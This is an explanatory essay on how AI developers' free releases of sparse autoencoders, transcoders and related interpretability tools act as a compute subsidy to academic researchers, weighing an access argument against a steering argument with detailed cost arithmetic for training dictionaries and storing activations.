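# Released interpretability artifacts as a compute subsidy to academic researchers

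## Released dictionaries and activations, and the two arguments about them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what an AI model computes between its input and its output. Much of their work now depends on first training auxiliary networks on the model under study, which is expensive. Since 2024 several AI developers, including Google DeepMind and Alibaba, have trained such networks on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and released them for free. These networks are artifacts, used here loosely to mean things that take a lot of computing to produce and that other people can reuse. They act as an in-kind subsidy to university groups, which receive a particular good rather than money or general computing time. One argument is that the artifacts let academics do research they could not otherwise pay for. Another is that they mainly draw outside research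 toward the developer's own methods and models.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Activations vary in length. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses activations of 512 numbers from a small research model called Pythia-70M, while one of the models in Alibaba's release, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has activations of 5,120 numbers.

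Researchers usually record activations at three places in a layer: the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens; the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, a running total to which both blocks add their results. Anyone with the model's parameters can record these activations by running text through it, but someone who can only chat with the model through a website cannot, so nearly everything below concerns open-weight models.

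A neuron is, roughly, one position in the list of numbers that makes up an activation. Most neurons do not track a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with a single meaning can sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones, possibly because the most frequent or important features get their own neurons.

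The leading explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference between concepts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this helps only if each concept is rare, because the interference would cancel the benefit if many were active at once.

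Superposition remains a hypothesis, and it is not the only way to get a polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and the text has four equally common, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model's average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

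Either way, the neuron is the wrong unit. The alternative is to look for directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. It has two halves, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write as an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

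$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is an activation of $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of those $M$ numbers to zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the learned directions, and together they make up the dictionary for one place in one model. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose this word to distinguish the learned direction from the concept it may or may not correspond to; much of the earlier literature calls both features.

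Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$, over billions of tokens' worth of activations, to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or strength of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. Without the penalty, the network could use every latent on every token, and its dictionary would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

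A toy case shows the trade. Suppose activations have four numbers and the dictionary has twelve latents. The model is reading a French court ruling about a dog, and at one token the activation is $x = (7.1,\ 3.9,\ 3.0,\ 8.2)$. Three latents are active: one for French text at strength 5, one for legal language at strength 10, and one for dogs at strength 5. The other nine are at zero, and so is the offset. The decoder adds up

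$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0,\,0) + 10\,(0,\,0,\,0.6,\,0.8) + 5\,(0.8,\,0,\,-0.6,\,0) = (7,\ 4,\ 3,\ 8)$$

The reconstruction error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.06. Let $S$ be the number of active latents and let $\lambda$ be 0.1, so the penalty is 0.3 and the loss is 0.36. A fourth latent could remove at most 0.06 of error but would add 0.1 to the penalty, so training discourages it. Dropping the dog latent would lower the penalty by 0.1 but raise the error to about 26. The example also shows the problem with neurons. The first number, 7.1, is mostly 3 from "French" plus 4 from "dogs", so a person who watched only that number would see it rise for both.

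Versions of the SAE differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. Early ones used the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' strengths. That penalty also shrinks every active latent toward zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by keeping only the $k$ largest latents for each activation (the TopK rule) and dropping the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, and penalised the count of active latents, as in the toy example.

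The loss has no term for meaning, so labels come later, when a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent is active and guesses what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each latent and then predict, from the description alone, how active the latent would be on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, a description about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. Researchers can also check a latent by removing it. When Cunningham and colleagues deleted a latent that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the probability the model gave to a following "s".

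An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model but not how it got there. A transcoder, as defined in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), takes an MLP block's input and approximates its output, again through a few active latents, so researchers can trace how earlier latents drive later ones. A cross-layer transcoder does this jointly for the MLP blocks of many layers. *Circuit Tracing* uses one as an interpretable replacement for those blocks to graph the steps behind a particular output.

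Each of these tools is specific to the place in a model where it was trained. A dictionary for layer 20 of one model can't be used directly at layer 21 or in another company's model. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so covering three places in each takes 126 dictionaries, even with only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity. A set of dictionaries that covers a model or model family in this way is called a suite.

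### The main releases

OpenAI's early release shows the problem that later releases set out to solve. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, whose parameters OpenAI does not publish. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), outsiders received the code, a full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small (a model from 2019) and a web page for browsing the latents of both models. A dictionary for GPT-4 would have been of little use to outsiders anyway, since they had no GPT-4 activations to feed into it.

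Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind said that work on proprietary models is hard for others to build on. They also thought that dictionaries for one layer were not enough to trace a computation through a model. Their suite for the open-weight Gemma 2 models has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or over 2,000 counting the variants with different sparsity, and more than 30 million latents. The CC-BY-4.0 licence allows nearly any reuse with credit, although the Gemma 2 models have a separate custom licence. To train the suite, the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes) so that it did not have to run the model again for every new SAE. These activations are also an expensive artifact, but the release consists only of SAE weights, evaluation results, a tutorial and a demonstration page.

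The successor is larger in every respect. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, and calls the result the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to that date. The release covers the base and chat-tuned models at all five sizes of Gemma 3, but it includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest sizes, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues explain that a multi-layer tool's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

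*Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers more varied models, but only their residual streams. It has SAEs for every layer of seven models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on any one token. Unlike most interpretability researchers, the team intended its SAEs for improving the kind of model it builds. In one case, a Qwen3 model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer in English.

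Suites can also come from outside the company that made the model. For *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The group used a public text collection and published its training code, so others could in principle repeat all of the training. According to the paper's comparison, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-4 work used proprietary text.

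Anthropic has released tools for other companies' models but not for its own model, Claude. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a software library, built by two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, for drawing graphs of a model's internal steps. The graphs for Gemma use transcoders from Gemma Scope, so one developer's release depends on another's. Natural language autoencoders followed a year later and don't use a dictionary. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, a second copy turns the paragraph back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation. The paragraphs are easier to read than a list of latents, but they sometimes contain invented details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and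 colleagues, 2026) evaluated the method on three Claude models and released trained versions for open ones. Training both copies is expensive, so a ready-made version is an artifact in the same sense as a suite of SAEs.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small models with most of their connections forced to zero from the start. Each neuron links to only a few dozen others, so a person can trace the connections directly. In this case, other researchers can reuse the models themselves.

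| Release | Date | Maker | Model studied | Method | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-4 autoencoders, Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 small; GPT-4 | TopK SAEs | The GPT-4 dictionary, apart from a viewer |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, some layers of 27B) | JumpReLU SAEs; one suite of transcoders | Training text; stored activations |
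| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | October 2024 | Fudan University and partners | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK SAEs; transcoders | Little: text, code and weights are public |
| Circuit tracer, Anthropic | May 2025 | Anthropic Fellows, Decode Research | Open-weight models, e.g. Gemma 2 2B | Graphs built on transcoders | Any means of running it on Claude |
| Sparse circuits, OpenAI | November 2025 | OpenAI | Small models of Python code | Training with most weights at zero | Any equivalent for its deployed models |
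| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | SAEs; transcoders; cross-layer transcoders (270M, 1B) | Pretraining text; stored activations |
| *Qwen-Scope* | April 2026 | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK SAEs, residual stream only | In-house training text |
| Natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude; several open models | Activation to text and back | Trained versions for Claude |

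Users can try most of these in a browser on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and lets visitors search over 50 million latents and other vectors. The large developers provide a large part of the supply of dictionaries, but Neuronpedia also hosts some from other people. David Chanin, for instance, has contributed SAEs for Gemma 4, which is one generation newer than the models Gemma Scope 2 covers.

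### The access argument

Lieberum and colleagues at Google give the main argument for releases in their abstract, where they write that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) limits research applications outside industry. A few months earlier, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad survey of open problems, made the similar point that an SAE can be orders of magnitude larger than the model it is meant to explain, and may be prohibitively expensive for larger models. If so, a group that pays for the training once and publishes the result lets researchers who could not afford it work in the field.

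Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

- **A1.** Work with dictionaries is worth doing.
- **A2.** Academics cannot afford to make adequate dictionaries themselves.
- **A3.** The released dictionaries suit the questions academics want to ask.
- **A4.** Academics can afford the costs that remain after the download.

The conclusion is that releases widen who can do interpretability.

The natural measure of the subsidy is the avoided cost, which is what a researcher would have spent to make an adequate substitute. This can be far less than the developer spent. A student who needs one dictionary for one layer avoids the cost of only that dictionary, even if the download includes many others. Where A2 is false, the release may save researchers real money without widening participation, because the same people would have done the same research and paid for it themselves. He and colleagues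 partly had this kind of saving in mind when they hoped that a shared suite would spare the field redundant training.

A3 is harder to satisfy than it seems. A dictionary suits a question only if it covers the right model, layers and kind of text, and if its latents are fine-grained enough to pick out what is being studied. Gemma Scope 2, for example, has no cross-layer transcoder for following a computation across all the layers of Gemma 3 27B. A4 concerns what recipients must still supply themselves: hardware that can run the model, disk space for any activations the project needs, labels for the latents, and the time of people who know how to do this work. If A4 fails, anyone can get the files for free, but they are useful only to groups that were already well equipped.

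The value of the whole subsidy depends on A1, because making a tool easier to obtain does not help much if the tool does not work. Interpretability researchers disagree about A1.

### The steering argument

The opposing argument concerns how the same saving affects researchers' choice of methods. Lieberum and colleagues note that before Gemma Scope, SAEs took more resources than older techniques such as probing (training a simple classifier on activations) or steering vectors (directions added to an activation to change the model's behaviour). A free suite changes that comparison, but only for the models it covers.

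- **S1.** A release cheapens one method on one model family.
- **S2.** Researchers follow cost.
- **S3.** The work so drawn serves the developer more than the work it displaces would have served the field.

S1 and S2 alone imply that releases pull outside work toward the developer's methods and models. That would not by itself be grounds for objection, since cheap telescopes also pull people into astronomy and nobody minds. The objection depends on S3, which is by far the hardest premise to establish because it requires weighing a benefit to a company against the value of research that nobody carried out.

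The argument does not depend on developers' motives, since a company that published its dictionaries purely out of generosity would change the relative costs of research in the same way. Still, developers are open about the work they would like to see. *Qwen-Scope* is presented as a foundation for community research on the Qwen model family in particular. When Anthropic released the circuit tracer, it said it looked forward to extensions that would improve the tools. McDougall and colleagues close their paper with a list of open problems. They are interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical tasks such as debugging odd model behaviour, and "less excited" about basic research into new SAE designs. Any research group might publish such a list, but it carries more weight when it comes with free tools for working on some of the problems.

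Both conclusions can be true, since one is about who can do interpretability and the other is about what they work on. A doctoral student with a single graphics card might download Gemma Scope 2 and write a thesis on how Gemma 3 refuses harmful requests. If the student could not have afforded any comparable project, the release widened access and also determined which company's model the thesis was about. A second student might have planned to use probes that need little compute on a non-profit laboratory's model, then switched to Gemma because the dictionaries were available. In that case the release changed the direction of the work without widening access. The proportion of each kind of student among the artifacts' users matters to both arguments, because S3 depends on interpretability work having been displaced, and the first student had none to displace.

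## What a dictionary costs to train and what academics can afford

Premise A2 of the access argument holds that academics cannot afford to make adequate dictionaries themselves. Whether that is true depends mostly on how many dictionaries a project needs, and the best-known compute figures are for entire suites. To produce Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. In their public announcement, they put the total at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. That comparison excludes the compute used to run a larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B was trained on. Google DeepMind trained a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, compared with hundreds of billions for the first suite.

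None of these totals gives the price of a single dictionary for one layer, but a student who needs one can work it out.

### The arithmetic for one dictionary

Take a mid-sized dictionary from Gemma Scope, with 131,072 latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 9B. An activation there has 3,584 numbers. The encoder and the decoder each need one weight for every pairing of a latent with one of those numbers, so the number of parameters is

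$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 3{,}584 \approx 0.94 \times 10^{9}$$

Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this width on 8 billion tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations: a multiplication and an addition when the SAE rebuilds the activation, and roughly twice as many when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter. That makes

$$6 \times (0.94 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

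The team's timings imply a total within 3% of this estimate. Eight TPUv3 chips, Google's own accelerators, took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of this width. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so the whole run would take 24.4 hours. Google rates each chip at 123 trillion operations a second, and the team reports reaching 50.8% of that. At that rate, eight chips perform 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 24.4 hours.

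The SAE also needs activations to learn from, and someone has to run Gemma on the 8 billion tokens to produce them. Such a run, in which the model processes text but does not itself learn, is a forward pass. It can stop at the layer in question. The first half of Gemma 2 9B has about 4.2 billion parameters, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers, and each one takes part in two operations per token:

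$$2 \times (4.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 6.7 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

So producing the activations takes more computing than training the dictionary on them, and the two together come to about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU (the kind of chip that most of this work runs on), has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real programs run well below that peak. At 40% of it, an H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training the dictionary takes about 80 H100-hours. Rental prices vary with the provider and the contract, but at an assumed 3 dollars an hour, training costs about 240 dollars.

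Gemma Scope's published training compute is 20% of GPT-3's, or 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.6 × 10²², so the two percentages roughly agree. By the same conversion as before, training the whole suite on H100s at 40% of peak would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost about $130,000, some 550 times as much as the single dictionary.

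### What small runs have cost in practice

Assuming 40% of peak is optimistic for a small group. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 1.5 billion tokens. Each took about 12 hours on one H100. The method above predicts about 3 hours, so the runs reached about 10% of the chip's peak. Part of the gap arose because the project shared its GPUs with other users and saved 28 snapshots of each SAE during training. Other groups would probably face part of it too, since Lieberum and colleagues found that with small dictionaries, moving activations onto the chip can take longer than training on them. At Chanin's efficiency, the Gemma 2 9B dictionary would take about 320 H100-hours and cost nearly 1,000 dollars.

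*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports training times for wider dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE with 262,144 latents has 1.2 billion parameters, somewhat more than the worked example. It took 0.127 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on one H100, so 8 billion tokens would take 69 hours, not counting Gemma's forward pass. This speed is about 24% of the H100's peak throughput, between the assumed utilization and what Chanin's runs achieved.

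With very wide dictionaries, memory is a tighter limit than time. Standard training stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, its latest adjustment and two running averages that smooth the adjustments. At four bytes per number, an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B fills about 77 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, before counting activations. chanind-goodfire stored each value in two bytes and each running average in one, and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them. This let the SAE train on the same H100 as the language model, at 0.78 seconds per batch. At that speed, training would take about 27 hours for 500 million tokens and about 850 hours for the 16 billion that Google used for dictionaries of this width.

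That demonstration lasted only 200 batches, so it shows that such an SAE will train on one GPU but not that the result is any good. The quality tests stopped at 524,288 latents. In those tests, storing each running average in one byte changed scores across 113 classification tasks by less than they vary between repeated runs of the same recipe. But it made the reconstruction error 23 times as high on the first token of a sequence, which has unusually large activations and was left out of the training data. A different way of rounding the averages reduced that error to about twice the full-precision level and added 1.6% to the time per batch.

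Academics without Google's storage can also generate activations during training instead of saving them to disk. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues at Fudan did this, and they report that it allows a single A100, the H100's predecessor, to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model. The drawback is that anyone who wants dictionaries of two widths at the same place in the model has to generate the same activations twice.

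The simplest way to cut training costs is to use less text. Alibaba Cloud reports training the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* on 0.5 billion sampled tokens, a sixteenth of the 8 billion that Google used for most widths. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a project on diffusion language models (which refine a whole passage over several steps), trained 36 SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B for comparison, using 150 million tokens and two A800 GPUs.

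It is hard to tell how much these savings reduce quality. In chanind-goodfire's tests, an eightfold increase in training text, from 114 million to 909 million tokens, left the benchmark score flat. The extra text may have been useless, or it may have brought an improvement too small for the benchmark to detect. Chanin's audit of the standard SAE benchmarks found the same weakness more widely. Scores on two of the measures tended to get worse the longer an SAE trained, and only 7 of 34 measures could confidently distinguish four similar SAEs. There is therefore no agreed threshold for "adequate" in premise A2. A cheaply trained dictionary may work well for one project and fail unnoticed in another.

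### What academic groups have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed academic researchers about the computing available to them, then timed training runs on the kinds of GPUs they had. It found that four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, a small research language model, in 18 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. The original training run used 64 GPUs for three days. The result is now dated, but it is a useful yardstick for how much compute a determined academic group could devote to one important run.

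More recent projects point to a similar scale. Chanin, of University College London and the non-profit Decode Research, ran every experiment on one H100 at a time. The listed experiments add up to between 700 and 850 H100-hours, and Chanin estimates that the whole project, including exploratory runs, took two to three times as much. Training the SAEs on Gemma took 84 of the listed hours, and testing their snapshots took 500 to 650. A free dictionary would therefore have saved only a small part of this project's listed compute.

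These examples come from people who had enough hardware to finish and publish. They would not include a department where several students share one ageing GPU, and even 320 H100-hours might be too much for that department. But a group with regular use of one or two modern GPUs can train a single dictionary in between a few days and two weeks, so A2 is false for such a group if it needs only one dictionary.

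The release still saves that group some trouble, because training an SAE can go wrong in ways that the loss does not reveal. One set of chanind-goodfire's runs used a learned threshold for each latent and aimed for 100 active latents per token. The result was 17 at full precision and 70 with compressed running averages. A group new to the method might need several such runs to get a usable dictionary, and each failed run would cost as much as the successful one. Lieberum and colleagues published evaluation results with their SAEs, so users also avoid some of the testing.

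### Why suites favour a central maker

Covering Gemma 2 9B takes 126 dictionaries. If 126 groups each trained one, at the width and token budget of the worked example, each group would spend about 32 H100-hours on training and, on average, 47 on the forward pass, for a combined total of roughly 9,900. A single forward pass through the whole model takes about 94 hours and produces the activations for every layer, so one group that trained all 126 dictionaries from that pass would need about 4,100 hours in total, less than half as many. This assumes that the group either trains all the dictionaries at once or saves the activations for later.

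Sharing the forward pass saves proportionally less compute as dictionaries get wider. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 9B has 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. Training it on 16 billion tokens takes about 500 H100-hours, compared with 94 for the forward pass through half the model.

The 126 dictionaries are also a much smaller set than Gemma Scope, which has about five levels of sparsity for each combination of model, place and width. Training five versions of the 126 dictionaries would take about 2.8 × 10²² operations, nearly half the published total. Much of the rest went into the million-latent dictionaries. Many projects would never use most of the suite.

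Alibaba's suite is a better guide to the minimum compute needed. *Qwen-Scope* lists the width, number of layers and sparsity levels for each of its seven models, which imply a total of 544 SAEs with about 253 billion parameters between them. If each SAE was trained once on 0.5 billion tokens, training took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, including the forward passes, or a little over 1% of the figure for Gemma Scope.

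| Job | Operations | H100-hours at 40% of peak | H100-hours at 10% of peak | Dollars, at 3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary on Gemma 2 9B: 131,072 latents, 8 billion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 80 | 320 | 240–960 |
| One dictionary on Gemma 2 9B: 1,048,576 latents, 16 billion tokens | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 600 | 2,400 | 1,800–7,200 |
| *Qwen-Scope*: 544 dictionaries, 0.5 billion tokens | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 570 | 2,300 | 1,700–6,900 |
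| All 126 places in Gemma 2 9B: 131,072 latents, 8 billion tokens | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | 16,000 | 12,000–49,000 |
| Gemma Scope: over 2,000 dictionaries | 6.3 × 10²² | 44,000 | 176,000 | 130,000–530,000 |

These estimates cover only successful training runs. They exclude tuning, failed runs, testing and engineers' time, all of which grow with the size of the suite. Gemma Scope 2 would be near the bottom of the table. If each of its trillion parameters was trained on 8 billion tokens, as was usual in the first suite, training alone would take about 34,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak throughput.

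Four H100s running continuously would take 15 months to produce Gemma Scope at 40% of peak throughput, and five years at 10%. No ordinary academic group could do that, so A2 holds for a suite of that size. The same four GPUs could produce a suite on the scale of Alibaba's in between six days and a little over three weeks. That is close to the Pythia-1B yardstick, and a well-equipped university group with the right expertise could manage it.

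One team's experience suggests caution about that lower estimate. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on three Qwen3 chat models with 14 H20-3e GPUs. The team is from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, so it was not a typical academic group. It covered every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, and it describes training a comprehensive suite as "still highly resource-intensive". But it used about 9 billion tokens of training text, 18 times Alibaba Cloud's figure for *Qwen-Scope*, and trained at three places in each layer of the smaller models. A group that trained at one place per layer on much less text would need far less compute.

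Llama Scope is the clearest case of academics making their own suite, although they had the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and another research institute as partners. So for suites, A2 is true of all but a few university groups. Those few can also publish what they make, as the Fudan group did, so the subsidy does not have to come from a company.

### Cross-layer tools

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $L$ layers, the tool needs $L$ encoders but a separate decoder for each pair of layers, of which there are $L(L+1)/2$. If each layer has $F$ latents and the activations have $d$ numbers, the number of parameters is

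$$F\,d\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and activations of 1,152 numbers, so with 16,384 latents per layer the tool has about 7 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, so with the same number of latents per layer the tool has about 177 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the model. A set of ordinary transcoders for the 27B model with the same latents would need about 11 billion.

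With the naive method, the work grows just as fast, because the computer multiplies every latent by every decoder direction even though nearly all the latents are zero. Google DeepMind avoided most of this work with sparse kernels, which are low-level GPU or TPU routines that skip the zeros. In the 27B example there are 32 million decoder directions. If 150 latents are active on a token and each contributes to at most 62 layers, the routine fetches at most 9,300 of those directions. Most of the remaining work is in the encoders, which still have to compute every latent. There is one encoder per layer, so this work grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For 8 billion tokens on Gemma 3 27B, the naive method would take about 6,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak. Skipping the zeros could in principle cut that to a few hundred, plus about 300 for the forward pass, although sparse routines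 rarely run as efficiently as dense ones.

Sparse kernels don't reduce memory use, however, because any latent might be active on the next token, so every latent's directions have to stay in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the 177-billion-parameter tool would fill the memory of 36 H100s, not counting activations. With the compressed formats that chanind-goodfire tested, 14 might be enough, but those tests covered only SAEs on single layers. Google split the decoders across many chips. It also shortened training by starting its multi-layer tools from finished single-layer dictionaries, leaving out latents that duplicated one already chosen from an earlier layer. A developer that already has a full suite of single-layer dictionaries can therefore train cross-layer tools in less time, and outsiders can start from the dictionaries Google published.

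The result for A2 depends on the size of the model. A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 1B would fit on two or three H100s with ordinary methods, so a well-equipped academic group could train one. For Gemma 3 27B, the obstacle is the number of GPUs that have to run at the same time, and a group with four can't compensate by training for longer. The case for A2 is strongest at this size, but the subsidy is missing because Gemma Scope 2 has no cross-layer transcoder for the 27B model, so users have to rely on ordinary transcoders. In Google's comparison on the 1B model, ordinary transcoders needed more latents to account for the same share of the model's computation, which makes the graphs larger and harder to read.

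## Stored activations and who can use them

Producing the activations for a mid-sized dictionary on Gemma 2 9B takes more compute than training the dictionary on them. A developer could therefore also subsidize outside researchers by publishing the activations it has already saved, which would let them train any dictionaries they liked without running the model.

People use "stored activations" for three different things. A raw store is the set of activations that a developer writes to disk to train dictionaries. Example texts are short passages on which a particular latent is most active, kept so that people can see what it responds to. Cached results are what a website saves after a visitor runs text through a model, so that it can show the same page again quickly. Google has not released its raw stores, and most of what outsiders can download is example texts.

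### Google's raw stores

Lieberum and colleagues stored each of the 3,584 numbers in a Gemma 2 9B activation in four bytes, so 8 billion activations from one place in the model fill about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Storing that many from every layer and place in the 2B and 9B models takes about 17 pebibytes. The rest of the 20-pebibyte total came from dictionaries that needed 16 billion tokens, from Gemma 2 27B and from a reserve of spare tokens.

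Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, but does not say how much of that was activations. Activations probably made up most of it. If the team again saved 8 billion activations at each place in the model, at four bytes per number, the activations from the base models at all five sizes of Gemma 3 would take up about 80 petabytes, including the MLP inputs that transcoders need.

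Neither store of activations is in the public repositories. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository for the Gemma 2 2B residual-stream SAEs, has folders of parameters for each layer, a licence and a readme. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the repository for one of the chat-tuned models in the second suite, lists only trained networks and their settings. The second suite's landing page is a repository with 6 kilobytes of text files.

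### Why Google saved them

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Saving them also let the team try different levels of sparsity and retrain SAEs as needed. Saving would have made less sense if the team had known every training setting in advance, because it could then have generated the activations once and fed them straight to all the SAEs. They recommend generating activations as needed when disks are small or slow.

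Training an SAE uses up activations so quickly that read speed is a serious constraint. In Google's set-up, a batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B was about 59 megabytes, and an SAE with 131,072 latents processed a batch every 45 milliseconds. A single training run therefore had to read 1.3 gigabytes a second. Google built servers that read each batch once and shared it among all the SAEs training on the same place in the model.

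Lieberum and colleagues expected storing activations to be cheaper in general than regenerating them, but at the prices a small group would probably pay, regenerating them is cheaper. Regenerating the 8 billion activations takes between 47 and 190 H100-hours, depending on efficiency, which costs 140 to 560 dollars at 3 dollars an hour. Storing them in the cloud would cost about 2,200 dollars a month, assuming a price of 20 dollars per terabyte per month, so even ten days of storage would cost more than running the model again. A group with its own disks would pay less for storage, as Google presumably did.

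### Why outsiders would gain little from them

If Google published the stored activations for one layer, downloading the 100 tebibytes at 1 gigabit per second would take about ten days, whereas one H100 could regenerate them in two to eight days. A university with a connection ten times as fast could finish the download in a day, but it would still need enough disk space to hold the files and disks fast enough to train from. The full 20 pebibytes would take almost six years to download at 1 gigabit per second.

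The dictionary is much easier to share than the activations it was trained on. With 131,072 latents and four bytes per parameter, it takes up 3.8 gigabytes, about 1/30,000 the size of the activations, and downloads in half a minute.

A raw store also covers only the text the developer chose. Someone studying how Gemma handles medical questions would still have to run the model on those questions. A published store would mainly help people who want to train new kinds of dictionary on general text, and they would need a lot of disk space.

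### Generating activations during training

Llama Scope avoided the storage problem by generating activations as they were needed. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 8,000, so it is far easier to keep the text and rerun the model. The language model first fills a temporary buffer in memory with activations. The SAE then trains on them in random order, because activations from the same document tend to be similar. Once the SAE has used half of them, the language model refills the buffer and the program reshuffles it.

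The drawback is that activations must be generated again for dictionaries of different sizes. He and colleagues estimate this repeated generation at one to two times what a saved store would have required. A suite like Gemma Scope, with about five sparsity levels for each dictionary size, would require even more repetition unless several SAEs were trained at the same time from one buffer.

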